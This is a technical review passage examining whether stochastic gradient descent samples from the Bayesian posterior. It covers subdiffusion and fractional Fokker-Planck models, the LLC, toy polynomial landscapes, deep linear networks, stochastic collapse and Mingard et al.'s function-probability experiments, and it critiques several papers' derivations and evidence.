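A network's weights often keep moving long after its loss has levelled off. If the steps were independent and the weights could move freely, their distance R from the starting point would grow as the square root of the number of steps t, as in Brownian motion. Slower growth is called subdiffusion, and faster growth is called superdiffusion. *Anomalous diffusion dynamics of learning in deep neural networks* (2020) reported that SGD is mainly superdiffusive at first and later becomes subdiffusive. Hennick and De Baerdemacker saw the same pattern in small networks.

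The walk dimension d_walk expresses the rate of growth:

R(t) ~ t^(1/d_walk)

The walk dimension equals 2 for Brownian motion and exceeds 2 for subdiffusion. With a walk dimension of 3, a run that takes 1,000 times as many steps gets ten times as far, compared with about 32 times for Brownian motion.

One cause of subdiffusion in physics is trapping. A particle jumps at random but waits between jumps, and long waits are so common that the average wait is infinite. If the probability density of a wait of length τ falls as τ^−(1+α), with α between 0 and 1, the mean squared displacement grows as t^α. The density p of many such particles obeys a time-fractional Fokker-Planck equation, which Hennick and De Baerdemacker adopt for SGD:

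𝒟ₜ^α p = ∇·(D∇p + γp∇L)

Here γ sets the strength of the downhill drift and D is the diffusion coefficient. (The paper prints a minus sign before γ, but its results require a plus.) The right side is that of the ordinary Fokker-Planck equation. On the left, the Caputo fractional derivative replaces the rate of change:

𝒟ₜ^α f(t) = (1/Γ(1−α)) ∫₀ᵗ f′(τ) / (t−τ)^α dτ

The factor with the gamma function Γ is only a normalising constant. The integral adds up all past rates of change and gives the recent ones the most weight. This dependence on the past reflects the particles that have been stuck for a long time. As α approaches 1, it disappears and the expression reduces to the ordinary derivative.

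### The spectral dimension and the LLC

The spectral dimension d_s describes how quickly a spreading process reaches new territory. If V_s(t) is the volume it has reached by time t, then

V_s(t) ~ t^(d_s/2)

In open d-dimensional space, Brownian motion reaches a radius of about √t and a volume of about t^(d/2), so d_s equals d. Dead ends and bottlenecks in a porous medium lower d_s.

Now suppose that the accessible volume within a distance R grows as R^(d_f), where d_f is the medium's fractal dimension. A process that has travelled a distance t^(1/d_walk) has then reached a volume of about t^(d_f/d_walk). Setting this equal to t^(d_s/2) gives d_walk = 2d_f/d_s, which physicists call the Alexander-Orbach relation. Hennick and De Baerdemacker put the LLC in place of d_f:

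d_walk = 2λ/d_s

This substitution is doubtful, because d_f describes how volume grows with distance, while λ describes how volume shrinks with the permitted excess loss. Hennick and De Baerdemacker acknowledge the difference but treat the two as ways of measuring the same kind of dimension. The modified relation fails, however, for the loss w₁² in a model with three weights. Langevin noise moves a run freely along the two flat directions, so both d_walk and d_s are 2 until the run nears the edge of parameter space. The valley floor has a d_f of 2, so the original relation correctly gives a walk dimension of 2. But λ is 1/2, so the modified relation gives 1/2, which would mean that distance grows as t².

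The paper also derives the bound d_s ≤ λ, on the grounds that SGD cannot reach more low-loss volume than exists. Given the modified relation, this bound is equivalent to d_walk ≥ 2. According to the proof, a walk dimension of exactly 2 would require a constant loss, but this does not exclude values below 2. The bound therefore restates the assumption that SGD is subdiffusive or Brownian.

### The local steady state

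In a steady state the left side of the equation is zero. If D is constant throughout a region and the same in every direction, the solution is the same as for Langevin dynamics, with D/γ as the temperature:

p(w) ∝ exp(−γL(w)/D)

This result does not depend on the fractional derivative. In *Does strange kinetics imply unusual thermodynamics?*, Sokolov, Klafter and Blumen explain that the subdiffusive equation has the same equilibrium as the ordinary one but approaches it without the usual exponential decay. Evidence that SGD is subdiffusive therefore does not support this steady state, which depends on the noise being isotropic and constant.

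Hennick and De Baerdemacker start from noise proportional to the Hessian, which is far from isotropic. They argue that a small enough learning rate or large enough batch brings the noise matrix arbitrarily close to a multiple of the identity. This is true only because the whole matrix shrinks towards zero. Noise that is 600 times stronger in one direction than in another remains 600 times stronger at every learning rate. An earlier section showed that noise proportional to the Hessian produces a round distribution in a quadratic valley of any shape.

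With γ = 1 and n training examples, the steady state is the likelihood at temperature D instead of 1/n, without a prior. Raising exp(−L/D) to the power nD gives exp(−nL), the likelihood of the data, and multiplying that by the prior and normalising gives the posterior.

To find D, the paper chooses a length scale ξ, large enough to average out small irregularities in the loss. Travelling a distance ξ takes a time of about ξ^(d_walk), and a diffusion coefficient is a squared distance divided by a time, so

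D_ξ = ξ^(2 − d_walk) = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d_s)

Even if many runs together reach this steady state, a single run need not sample it. Rebenshtok and Barkai (2008), in *Weakly non-ergodic Statistical Physics*, studied particles with infinite average waits in a confining potential. No matter how long the paths are, the time average of a quantity differs from path to path, with a variance of 1 − α times the quantity's variance across the equilibrium population. If α is 0.66 and half of all runs are in each of two regions at equilibrium, the share of time a run spends in a given region has a standard deviation of 29 percentage points across runs.

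*Almost Bayesian* assumes that an approximate steady state exists and lists this as a limitation. Label noise, for example, could keep probability circulating. The abstract of the 2026 conference version adds the qualifier "if it exists" to the steady state and omits the preprint's sentence about empirical verification.

### Can the model compare regions with different LLCs?

The derivation holds only if D is constant within a region. Hennick and De Baerdemacker treat d_s as a constant of the training run, so they interpret this condition as a locally constant λ. Such a region contains no solutions with different LLCs to choose between. Each region also has its own normalising constant, and the derivation does not determine the relative probability of different regions.

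The effect of letting D vary from place to place depends on where D appears in the equation. As the paper writes the equation, every point on a connected valley floor with zero loss has the same density, whatever the value of D. Any preference for a low LLC would then come from the volume around the floor, as in ordinary Langevin dynamics. If D is inside the gradient, as in the standard equation for SGD, the density on the floor is proportional to 1/D. For a fixed d_s, this favours low LLCs if ξ is below 1 and high LLCs if ξ is above 1. The paper states that D is higher where the LLC is low. This is true only for ξ above 1, but the paper's experiment uses ξ = 0.5.

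One result in the paper does compare regions. It concerns the time a run takes to leave a region whose walls stand at an excess loss of ε:

T(ε) ∝ ε^λ / (D × capacity of the exits)

For ε = 0.0001, a run stays ten times as long in a region with an LLC of 1/4 as in one with an LLC of 1/2, if D, the exits and the constants in the volume law are the same. This estimate resembles Wang and Zhu's formula and supports the preference claim under similar conditions, with isotropic noise. It also leaves out the slope of the loss inside the region, and it doesn't follow from the fractional equation.

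### Measurements of weight displacement

Hennick and De Baerdemacker tracked how far the weights of several networks moved. They continued to train three small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, for 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001. They also adapted image classifiers to Tiny ImageNet, first training a new output layer with Adam and then switching to SGD for 2,000 steps. In each case they fitted a straight line to log R against log t:

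| Network | LLC λ | Fitted slope | Spectral dimension d_s | r² of the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-1M | 32 | 0.33 | 21.4 | 0.98 |
| TinyLlama-15M | 76.1 | 0.32 | 48.3 | 0.98 |
| TinyStories-33M | 39.3 | 0.49 | 38.7 | 0.98 |
| ResNet18 | 72.05 | 0.004 | 0.57 | about 1 |
| ResNet34 | 73.5 | 0.004 | 0.62 | about 1 |
| VGG16 | 159.7 | 0.001 | 0.14 | about 1 |

In every row d_s is below λ, which the paper presents as support for the theory. But the paper does not measure d_s separately. It calculates d_s as 2λ times the fitted slope, so d_s ≤ λ means only that the slope is at most 1/2. Any other positive number in place of λ would have passed or failed the test in exactly the same cases. The LLC also cancels out of the diffusion coefficient, which becomes ξ^(2 − 1/slope). (The cancellation is only approximate for runs in which λ changed during training.)

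The test failed once with Adam, when TinyStories-1M had a slope of 0.57 and a spectral dimension of 36.6, above its LLC of 32.05. Hennick and De Baerdemacker say their theory does not cover adaptive optimisers, which can have several spectral dimensions in one run.

The image classifiers' tiny slopes may have a simpler explanation, which is that the networks had almost stopped moving. At a slope of 0.004, displacement grows by only 3% between step 1 and step 2,000. If the distance includes the earlier movement under Adam, a nearly stationary network would give this result in any landscape. The earlier layers were also frozen during the Adam stage, and the paper does not mention unfreezing them. If they stayed frozen, only a linear output layer was being trained. That is a convex problem with the usual classification loss, but the paper's bound assumes a non-convex one.

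Subdiffusion can occur without traps or degeneracy. In a quadratic bowl with gradient noise covariance proportional to the Hessian, SGD's variance levels off at the same value in every direction, but this takes about 1/(2ηa) steps in a direction with curvature a. If the number of directions with curvature above a is proportional to a^(−2/3), the number in which the variance has leveled off grows as t^(2/3). The distance R then grows as t^(1/3) over a long period, which matches the slope for TinyStories-1M. Every direction in this bowl is curved, so the model is regular and its LLC is d/2.

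*The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* gives a related explanation for networks trained on ImageNet. It models the end of training as motion in a quadratic basin and attributes the rate of diffusion to the basin's curvatures and the training settings. Changing the learning rate, batch size or momentum moved a ResNet-18 between subdiffusion and superdiffusion. Raising the learning rate even lowered the diffusion exponent.

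In the MNIST experiments, the LLC did little to determine how the weights moved. Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained 50 copies of one network from different starting weights. The final LLCs all lay between 18 and 24, but the spectral dimensions ranged from −0.3 to 15.5. They attribute the negative values to negative LLC estimates early in training. Across a range of training settings, the spectral dimension correlated substantially with the learning rate, while the LLC hardly did. They regard this as support for the theory. But the spectral dimension is calculated partly from the fitted slope, so the result mainly shows that the learning rate affects how the weights spread.

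In runs with large batches and low learning rates, total displacement correlated with the average LLC, and this correlation does not depend on how d_s is defined. But training that progresses further could increase both quantities, and the correlation did not hold for Adam. Adam's solutions had a lower average LLC than SGD's (3.1 versus 12.5) and lower test accuracy (90.4% versus 94.1%).

### SGD and SGLD on the two-moons data

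Only one experiment compares SGD with a posterior. Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 64 units to separate two interlocking crescents of points, with 512 examples in total. They ran SGD from 500 random starts and discarded the runs that did not converge. They then sampled with SGLD, grouped the solutions into clusters, and compared the fraction of SGD solutions in each cluster with the fraction of SGLD solutions.

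SGD's solutions tended to have low LLCs. This does not establish a preference among solutions of equal loss, because the histogram has no baseline for how common low-LLC solutions are or how easily SGD reaches them from random weights. SGD's shares also differed from SGLD's, favoring one cluster. After tempering with ξ = 0.5, the shares nearly agreed, with a KL divergence of 0.009 and a Jensen-Shannon divergence (a symmetric variant of KL) of 0.003.

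However, Hennick and De Baerdemacker chose the values of ξ that brought the theory's predicted distribution closest to the observed SGD distribution, so the close agreement is partly a result of the fit. With two clusters and one exponent for both, tempering could turn any unequal split into any other split that favours the same cluster. More clusters would make the test harder to pass, but the paper does not repeat it on new data with ξ fixed in advance.

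The fitted value also conflicts with the paper's claim that SGD concentrates more heavily than the posterior in the areas it can reach. A subdiffusive process has d_walk above 2, so ξ = 0.5 makes D greater than 1. With γ = 1, as in the paper's derivation, SGD's temperature is then more than 512 times the posterior's, which makes its distribution much broader. For example, a network that guesses between the two classes has a log loss of 0.69, and exp(−L/D) would give it at least half the density of a perfect one. If γ is the learning rate of 0.01, the distribution is broader still.

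The SGD runs also had little time to reach a steady state. With batches of 128, 200 passes through the data amount to 800 steps. At a learning rate of 0.01, the starting point's influence fades substantially over those steps only in directions with curvature above about 0.125. The share of runs in each cluster may therefore depend largely on the random starting weights.

To estimate the reference distribution, Hennick and De Baerdemacker started SGLD from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and the lowest LLC, because they expected the posterior to concentrate there. They drew 1,000 samples per run, ten steps apart, at a learning rate of 0.00001. Chains this short may never leave the clusters they start in, so the SGLD shares could partly reproduce the choice of starting points. *From Global to Local* (2025), a benchmark for samplers of this kind, highlights negative results suggesting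 that they may not converge globally in degenerate landscapes, although they recover useful local information. Comparing how much probability different clusters receive requires global convergence.

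## Simulations on landscapes whose degeneracy is known

In the two-moons experiment, Hennick and De Baerdemacker had to estimate both the LLCs and the posterior, and errors in either could distort the comparison with SGD. A loss with one or two weights avoids this problem, because researchers can choose a polynomial whose LLC they can calculate at every minimum and compute the posterior on a grid. They can then run SGD many times and compare the distribution of its endpoints with the posterior.

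### Four polynomial landscapes

Corlouer and Macé (2024), in *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, did this with models that predict y as Q(w)x, where x is the input and Q is a polynomial in the weights w. Inputs and targets are independent standard Gaussians, so the best prediction is always zero and the weights are optimal wherever Q(w) = 0. With the loss ½(y − Q(w)x)², the excess loss is K(w) = ½Q(w)². The table leaves out the factor ½.

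| Loss | LLC at the minima | What SGD did |
|---|---|---|
| (w + w₀)²(w − w₀)⁴ | 1/2 at −w₀, 1/4 at w₀ | Almost all runs moved to w₀ |
| (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁² | 1/2 on the line w₁ = 0, 1/3 at the origin | Runs drifted slowly towards the origin |
| (w − w₀)⁶(w + w₀)⁴ | 1/4 at −w₀, 1/6 at w₀ | No run crossed from −w₀ to w₀ |
| (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁⁴ | 1/4 on the whole line w₁ = 0, with multiplicity 2 at the origin | Runs stopped on the line |

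These LLCs come from the volume law. The formula in the post gives values twice as large.

### Escape from a quadratic minimum

For the first loss, Corlouer and Macé set w₀ to 1.8 and started 10,000 runs at random points between the two minima. A third of this interval lies in the quadratic basin. Each run took 500 steps with a learning rate of 0.01 and a batch size of 20. The number of runs in the quadratic basin fell exponentially, and almost all runs reached the quartic minimum. With 10,000 examples, the posterior also favours the quartic minimum, by about 59 to one.

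SGD and the posterior agree here for different reasons. The curvature at the quadratic minimum is 168, so its product with the learning rate is 1.7, and gradient descent becomes unstable when this product exceeds 2. The curvature varies from batch to batch, and about one batch in four exceeds this limit, so the step overshoots the minimum and lands further from it than it started. A few such steps can carry a run out of the basin. Langevin noise of the same strength would almost never do so, because the barrier is 23.9 high and the temperature at the minimum is 0.042, which puts a factor of about exp(570) in the waiting time.

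The effects of changing the settings support this explanation. Runs escaped only if the learning rate was above about 0.007 and w₀ was above about 1.6. Moving the minima further apart raises the barrier, but it made escape easier because it also sharpens the quadratic minimum. Batch size had little effect, although it determines the temperature in the Langevin picture. So SGD seems to have left the regular minimum because its curvature was too sharp for the step size. When w₀ was smaller, runs stayed in that minimum, even though the LLCs were the same.

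### Two degenerate minima

Both minima of the third loss have zero curvature, so neither is sharp. Corlouer and Macé never saw a run cross from the quartic minimum to the sextic one, with or without momentum. More runs ended at the sextic minimum, but only because more started in its wider basin. If the starting points are uniform between the minima, 60% of them fall in that basin.

The posterior's preference is also weak here. The odds in favour of the sextic minimum grow only as n^(1/12), so n must increase 4,096-fold to double them. With w₀ = 1 and n = 10,000, the odds are roughly four to one. That gives the posterior a share of nearly 80%, not far from SGD's 60%, but only the posterior's share would change with n.

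### Where the noise vanishes

The two-dimensional losses have a line of minima at w₁ = 0, with no barrier anywhere along it. What SGD does on this line depends on the gradient noise. The gradient of a single example's loss is −x(y − Qx)∇Q, and its covariance is

C(w) = (1 + 2Q²) ∇Q ∇Qᵀ

At a minimum of K, Q is zero, so C equals ∇Q∇Qᵀ, which is also the Hessian of K. The noise therefore has no component in any degenerate direction.

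In the second loss, Q = (w₁² + w₂²)w₁. On the line w₁ = 0, ∇Q is (w₂², 0), so noise pushes a run off the line but not along it. Off the line, the loss slopes down towards the origin. Corlouer and Macé describe the resulting path as a zigzag.

The size of this drift follows from the earlier results for SGD near a quadratic minimum. With learning rate η and batch size B, w₁ has variance η/(2B) across the line, and w₂ changes by an average of −η²w₂³/B per step. The drift weakens near the origin, unlike the pull in Larsson's isotropic-noise theorem, which strengthens there. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a batch size of 20, a run that starts at w₂ = 1 needs about 300,000 steps to halve its distance from the origin, and about ten million to reduce it to a tenth. This explains why the runs had not reached the origin after 5,000 steps, and why their distribution differed from the posterior. Corlouer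 and Macé conjecture that the two distributions agree in the limit of infinite time. The origin is both the flattest point on the line and the one with the lowest LLC, so we cannot tell from the drift which property SGD favours.

In the fourth loss, Q = (w₁² + w₂²)w₁², and ∇Q is zero everywhere on the line, so the gradient of every batch is also zero there. Corlouer and Macé ran 1,000 trajectories for 5,000 steps at the same learning rate and batch size. The runs approached the line and stopped, so their distances from the origin stayed constant. By contrast, the posterior for 5,000 examples had more of its mass near the origin.

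This is clear evidence against the distribution claim, but weaker evidence about the preference claim than it seems. Corlouer and Macé write that the origin has a higher LLC than the rest of the line, by which they mean it is more degenerate. By the volume law, a more degenerate point has a lower LLC, and here the two LLCs are equal. In polar coordinates the loss is r⁸cos⁴θ and the area element is r dr dθ, so the r and cos θ factors both give an exponent of 1/4. Only the multiplicity is higher at the origin, and it affects the posterior only logarithmically.

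The table gives the share of the posterior with |w₂| above 1/2, under a uniform prior on the square [−1, 1]². For a distribution spread evenly along the line, this share would be 50%.

| Loss | n = 5,000 | n = 5 million |
|---|---|---|
| (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁² | 17% | 5% |
| (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁⁴ | 36% | 25% |

SGD therefore stalled in a landscape where the posterior itself concentrates very slowly. The stalling does not depend on this slow concentration, because SGD would also stop on a line of minima with no gradient noise even if the line led to a point with a much lower LLC.

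### Stalling and diffusion

An earlier section described experiments in which the weights spread steadily in nearly flat directions, which seems to contradict these results. But a flat average loss does not determine how much gradient noise remains. Consider 5,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.01 and a batch size of 20, in three kinds of flat direction:

- *Opposing examples.* Half of the examples have a slope of 1 and the other half a slope of −1, so the average loss is flat. Every batch with an unequal mix moves the weight, and the runs spread with a standard deviation of 0.16.
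- *Slight curvature.* The curvature is 0.0001 and the noise variance equals it. The runs still diffuse, but with a standard deviation of only 0.0016.
- *No noise.* The loss of every single example is flat. A run does not move in this direction unless something else pushes it.

Noise in other directions can provide this push, as in the zigzag. Ziyin, Wang and colleagues (2024) proved in *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* that, for a broad class of continuous symmetries, gradient noise moves the weights steadily along the degenerate direction to a unique point. SGD stalls completely only if noise is absent both along and across the valley.

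### A mixture model near a singularity

*Stochastic Gradient Descent Distribution versus Posterior*, an online tutorial with code, makes the same kind of comparison in a statistical model. The data are 200 points from an equal mixture of two Gaussians with means 0 and 0.3. The model has two parameters, the weight a of the second Gaussian and its mean b. If either is zero, the other has no effect, so the model is singular along the lines a = 0 and b = 0. The true values, a = 0.5 and b = 0.3, are close to these lines but not on them.

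The tutorial runs SGD for 300,000 steps at the learning rate that should match the posterior temperature, and computes the posterior on a grid:

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Best fit to the data | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Average of SGD | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Posterior mean | 0.34 | 0.24 |

The average position of SGD is much closer to the posterior mean than to the best fit, although SGD's distribution and the posterior have visibly different shapes. With the learning rate of 0.1 included, the quadratic theory predicts variances of 0.0004 and 0.0052 along the two main axes, close to the measured values of 0.0005 and 0.0045. The tutorial reports that the theory overestimates SGD's variance about tenfold because its formula omits the learning rate. Even with this correction, the theory fails to predict the average position and the direction of greatest spread.

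For comparison, the tutorial fits a regular model, a single Gaussian with unknown mean and standard deviation. It calls the match with the posterior excellent, but this is a judgement by eye. According to the formulas in the earlier sections, SGD's distribution should be about 1.4 times as wide as the posterior in the logarithm of the standard deviation.

### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in succession. It can compute only linear functions, but its loss has many degenerate critical points. Researchers can calculate its LLC exactly, so *From Global to Local* uses such networks as a benchmark.

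In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues trained these networks to imitate a fixed matrix, the teacher. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, or modes, whose strengths are its singular values. If s is the strength of a mode in the teacher and w its strength in the network, then training raises w from near zero to s. Under assumptions that keep the layers balanced and the modes separate, each mode of an L-layer network follows its own equation:

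dw = [L w^(2(L−1)/L) (s − w) + a term of order η/B] dt + √D(w) dW

D(w) = (η/B) L² [2(s − w)² + σ²] w^(4(L−1)/L)

Here W is Brownian motion and σ² is the variance of the label noise. Without label noise, D is zero before the network starts to learn a mode and after it has fully learned it. It peaks in between, at w = s/2 in a two-layer network and w = 3s/5 in a four-layer one.

The stationary distribution depends on the label noise. Without it, all the probability collapses onto w = s, the same endpoint that gradient descent reaches. With it, w has approximately a Gaussian distribution around s, with variance

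(η/2B) L σ² s^(2(L−1)/L)

For n examples, the posterior variance of a mode's strength s is about σ²/n, whatever the value of s. In a four-layer network, SGD's variance for a mode of strength 0.4 is a quarter of that for a mode of strength 1, so SGD does not sample from the posterior at any temperature.

Corlouer and colleagues compared SGD with two simulated Langevin processes, an isotropic one and an anisotropic one that used SGD's noise covariance, recomputed at every step. The layers were mostly 12 × 12 matrices, the teacher had singular values of 1, 0.7 and 0.4, and SGD used a learning rate of 0.005 and one fresh example per step. Without label noise, the final strength of the largest mode was almost exactly 1 in every SGD run. It varied somewhat under the anisotropic process and most under the isotropic one. Smaller time steps reduced the variation in the anisotropic simulation, so at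 least part of that variation was numerical error. Even the anisotropic process didn't match SGD's speed in one comparison, where it learned all the modes in 30 units of time and SGD took 200.

SGD learned the modes in order of decreasing strength, as noiseless gradient descent does. Noise changed the length of the stages but not their order. So the progression from simple to complex solutions that the sequence claim predicts can occur without anything resembling posterior sampling.

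### One-way jumps to lower rank

Noise can have a larger effect when the loss has several local minima and training uses weight decay. Wang and Jacot (2023), in *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs*, studied matrix completion, in which a deep linear network fills in the missing entries of a matrix. With more than two layers, the regularised loss has separate local minima whose matrices have different ranks (the number of nonzero singular values). Weight decay also keeps the gradient noise from vanishing at these minima.

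Wang and Jacot proved that, with small enough weight decay and learning rate, SGD can jump from a minimum to one of lower rank but can never jump back. The proof relies on the small chance that SGD draws entries from only r columns for long enough that weight decay shrinks the other columns almost to zero. The gradient is then too weak to restore them.

This result contradicts the claim that SGD samples from the Bayesian posterior. A posterior on the same loss gives every region some probability, and Langevin dynamics can move both into and out of the region of rank 1 or less. But SGD eventually enters that region and stays there, even if no matrix of rank 1 fits the data. Wang and Jacot conclude that SGD's stationary distribution is a misleading description of training, and that its behaviour at intermediate times matters more.

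Wang and Jacot acknowledge that these waits can be "absurdly large" on average. In their main experiment, the network is trained on three entries of a 2 × 2 matrix, with 1s on the diagonal and 0.25 below it. Setting the missing entry to 4 gives a matrix of rank 1. A three-layer network with a learning rate of 0.2 and a weight decay of 0.1 jumped to rank 1 after about 2,000 steps. When copies of it were trained further with gentler settings, those taken after the jump filled in the missing entry correctly and those taken before it did not. With 0.1 in place of 0.25, none of five three-layer networks jumped within 5,000 steps, but all five four-layer networks did. Their proof requires independent draws, so it does not cover training on shuffled data.

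In this example, the jump to lower rank leaves the LLC unchanged. The training loss, excluding weight decay (which acts as the prior), curves upwards in exactly three directions near either kind of solution, one for each observed entry, so the LLC is 3/2 at both.

### Attraction to simpler subnetworks

*Stochastic Collapse* describes a related effect that does not require weight decay. If all the weights into and out of a neuron are zero, and its activation function is zero at zero, no batch can change those weights. Two neurons in the same layer with identical incoming and outgoing weights receive identical updates, so they remain identical. Both conditions define invariant sets of the kind mentioned earlier.

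Suppose that θ measures the distance from one of these sets. Close to it, SGD in continuous time follows

dθ = −hθ dt + ζθ dW

where h is the curvature of the loss and ζ sets the strength of the noise, which vanishes at θ = 0. The logarithm of θ then changes at an average rate of −h − ζ²/2. SGD therefore approaches the set if h + ζ²/2 is positive, which is possible even if h is negative and the set lies on a ridge of the loss.

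The loss ¼(θ² − μ)² has minima at ±√μ and a local maximum at zero. Once ζ exceeds √(2μ), every run collapses to that maximum. For μ = 1 and 100 examples, the posterior density there is about 10⁻¹¹ times the density at the minima. *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) reports a milder version of this behavior in a ReLU network, where SGD began to escape some saddle points only long after training started, despite the gradient noise.

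The same mechanism acts on the modes of a two-layer linear network. *Stochastic Collapse* shows that noise prevents the network from learning a mode whose strength is below ηζ²/2, where η is the learning rate and ζ² is the variance of the gradient noise. Corlouer and colleagues found that noise hardly alters what a network learns, but their weakest mode had a strength of 0.4, far above the threshold of about 0.00025 implied by their learning rate, batch size and label noise.

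There is also evidence from two larger image classifiers. A VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 developed large groups of neurons with nearly identical incoming and outgoing weights. Higher learning rates generally left fewer independent neurons. Extending the initial phase at a high learning rate also reduced their number, even after accuracy had levelled off, and test accuracy was higher once the learning rate dropped. Batch size had a more complicated effect, although a simple theory based on η/B predicts fewer independent neurons with smaller batches. A network with fewer independent neurons may well have a lower LLC, but these experiments did not measure the LLC.

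### From toy landscapes to large networks

The counterexamples in these simulations and theorems show that SGD does not sample the posterior in general, even after a very long time, and that it can fail to reach the most degenerate solution even when no barrier is in the way. They cannot show how often large networks encounter such cases.

Corlouer and Macé's models have only one polynomial Q, so the noise at a minimum points in at most one direction. In a large network, different examples produce noise in many directions, so points where all the noise disappears should be less common. However, if the network can fit every training example exactly, SGD has no noise to move it to another solution once it reaches one.

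Corlouer and Macé also point out that developers do not usually train large language models to convergence, and that the critical points encountered during training are more often saddles than minima. A model may pass near many degenerate saddles without settling at any. For such models, stalling would mainly affect how long each stage of training lasts. Drift along a valley could also be too slow to matter, since even in two dimensions it takes hundreds of thousands of steps at ordinary settings.

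## Comparing trained networks with samples from the posterior

In a large network, comparing SGD with the posterior weight by weight is impractical. Two training runs practically never end at the same weights, and swapping two hidden units or rescaling a ReLU unit changes the weights but not the function the network computes. Even a million runs would give far too few points to estimate a density in a space of perhaps a million dimensions. Functions are easier to compare because a classifier can produce only finitely many patterns of labels on a finite set of inputs, and some patterns recur from run to run.

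### Functions as strings of labels

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested the function claim on networks that classified every example in a fixed training set S correctly. They counted two such networks as the same function if they gave the same labels on a fixed test set E, which usually had 100 examples and two possible labels. With 100 test examples, a function is a string of 100 zeros and ones, so there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions.

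For each function f, they compared two probabilities. The first, P_OPT(f | S), is the probability that an optimiser arrives at f from random starting weights. To estimate it, they trained a network until it first completed a pass through the data with no training errors, recorded its labels on E, and started again with new random weights. In a typical experiment, they repeated this 10,000 to 1,000,000 times.

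P_B(f | S) is the posterior probability of f. The prior over weights is nearly the same as the distribution of starting weights, and the likelihood is 1 if f labels every training example correctly and 0 otherwise. Bayes' rule then gives, for every f that fits S,

P_B(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

where P(f) is the probability that a network with random weights computes f, and P(S) is the total probability of all the functions that fit S. Sampling weights at random until they fit would give the same distribution. All of the variation in P_B among fitting functions comes from the untrained network, so if P_OPT matches P_B, training adds no preference of its own.

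### The Gaussian-process approximation

Random weights almost never fit 10,000 examples, so Mingard and colleagues replaced the finite network with an infinitely wide one. A wide random network's output is a sum of many small contributions, so as the width grows, its outputs on any finite set of inputs approach a joint Gaussian distribution. The limiting distribution over functions is a Gaussian process, whose covariance depends only on the architecture and the scale of the random weights.

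Let K be the matrix of covariances between training inputs, K⁎ between training and test inputs, and K⁎⁎ between test inputs. If the training targets y (−1 or 1) equal the outputs plus Gaussian noise of variance σ², the posterior over test outputs is Gaussian with

mean = K⁎ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

covariance = K⁎⁎ − K⁎ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ K⁎

Mingard and colleagues set σ² to 0.002, drew samples from this distribution and took the sign of each output as the label. These formulas suit networks trained with squared error. For cross-entropy they used the 0–1 likelihood. The posterior then has no exact solution, so they approximated it by expectation propagation, which replaces it with a Gaussian. This approximation tends to make the probabilities too small, so they multiplied them by a constant to make them add up to one. The constant was about 3.6 for their main network but 97 and 115,000 for two others.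 The cross-entropy results are therefore useful for comparing probabilities but are a poor guide to their absolute values.

### How closely the two probabilities agree

Mingard and colleagues tested fully connected networks, convolutional networks and an LSTM (a network that reads text in sequence). The networks classified handwritten digits as odd or even, clothing images into two groups, film reviews as positive or negative, and radar signals from the ionosphere into two classes. The experiments used plain SGD and its variants Adam, Adagrad, Adadelta and RMSprop.

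In their main experiment, Mingard and colleagues used a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units and trained it on 10,000 digits with squared error. They ran SGD a million times and drew a million samples from the posterior. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods. The two probabilities of each function usually agreed to within a factor of ten, whereas the average posterior probability of a function that fits the training data is about 10⁻³⁰.

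The paper presents this agreement in scatter plots and does not give correlation coefficients. It does report how much of each distribution falls on functions that both methods found:

| Experiment, with squared error | Optimiser runs on shared functions | Posterior samples on shared functions | Test error, optimiser | Test error, posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, SGD | 97.7% | 99.96% | 1.88% | 1.61% |
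| Film reviews, Adadelta | 77.0% | 54.1% | 5.22% | 5.04% |
| Ionosphere, Adam | 99.8% | 43.1% | 4.59% | 5.41% |
| Digits, 20% of training labels randomised, SGD | 24.3% | 99.3% | 13.4% | 5.80% |

A low share does not always mean disagreement, because two samples from the same distribution overlap little when the probability is spread over many functions. The film-review experiment also had only 2,200 training runs. But sampling error cannot explain the last row, where nearly all the posterior probability was on functions that SGD also found, while three quarters of the SGD runs produced functions that never appeared among the posterior samples.

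The posterior also predicted the effect of a change in architecture. Adding max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each small patch of an image, made the best common function more likely under both the posterior and Adam. Adam's average test error on the clothing images fell from 2.25% to 1.96%.

Posterior probabilities vary by hundreds of orders of magnitude and fall roughly exponentially as the number of test errors rises. A million training runs can't measure SGD's probabilities much below one in a million. Mingard and colleagues infer that SGD rarely finds functions with many errors, but they only conjecture that its probabilities fall in the same way.

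### Effects of the optimiser and the data

The posterior does not depend on the batch size or the optimiser, so if these affect the results, SGD is departing from it. For the digit network with cross-entropy, they had a clear effect on the average test error:

| Optimiser | Batch size | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 32 | 1.13% |
| Adam | 128 | 2.20% |
| Adam | 512 | 2.67% |
| Adam, learning rate four times higher | 512 | 2.14% |
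| Adagrad | 128 | 2.63% |
| Adadelta | 128 | 1.23% |
| RMSprop | 128 | 1.02% |

With squared error, the effect of batch size reversed, and larger batches gave lower test error. Mingard and colleagues call these differences second-order, which is fair on a scale of many orders of magnitude. But the differences more than double the error rate, which matters to someone who uses the network.

Agreement was also weaker when the posterior was less concentrated. With 1,000 training digits instead of 10,000, only about 40% of Adagrad's runs ended at functions that posterior sampling also found. Randomised labels had a similar effect. To explain this, Mingard and colleagues compare the volume of weights that compute a function with the function's basin of attraction, the set of starting weights from which training reaches it. If the volumes of different functions differ by many orders of magnitude,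 the sizes of their basins should roughly follow the volumes. If the volumes are more alike, other features of the landscape can determine where SGD goes. This argument does not require SGD to reach a stationary distribution, and they regard this kind of explanation as more suitable than one based on equilibrium for runs that stop as soon as they fit the data.

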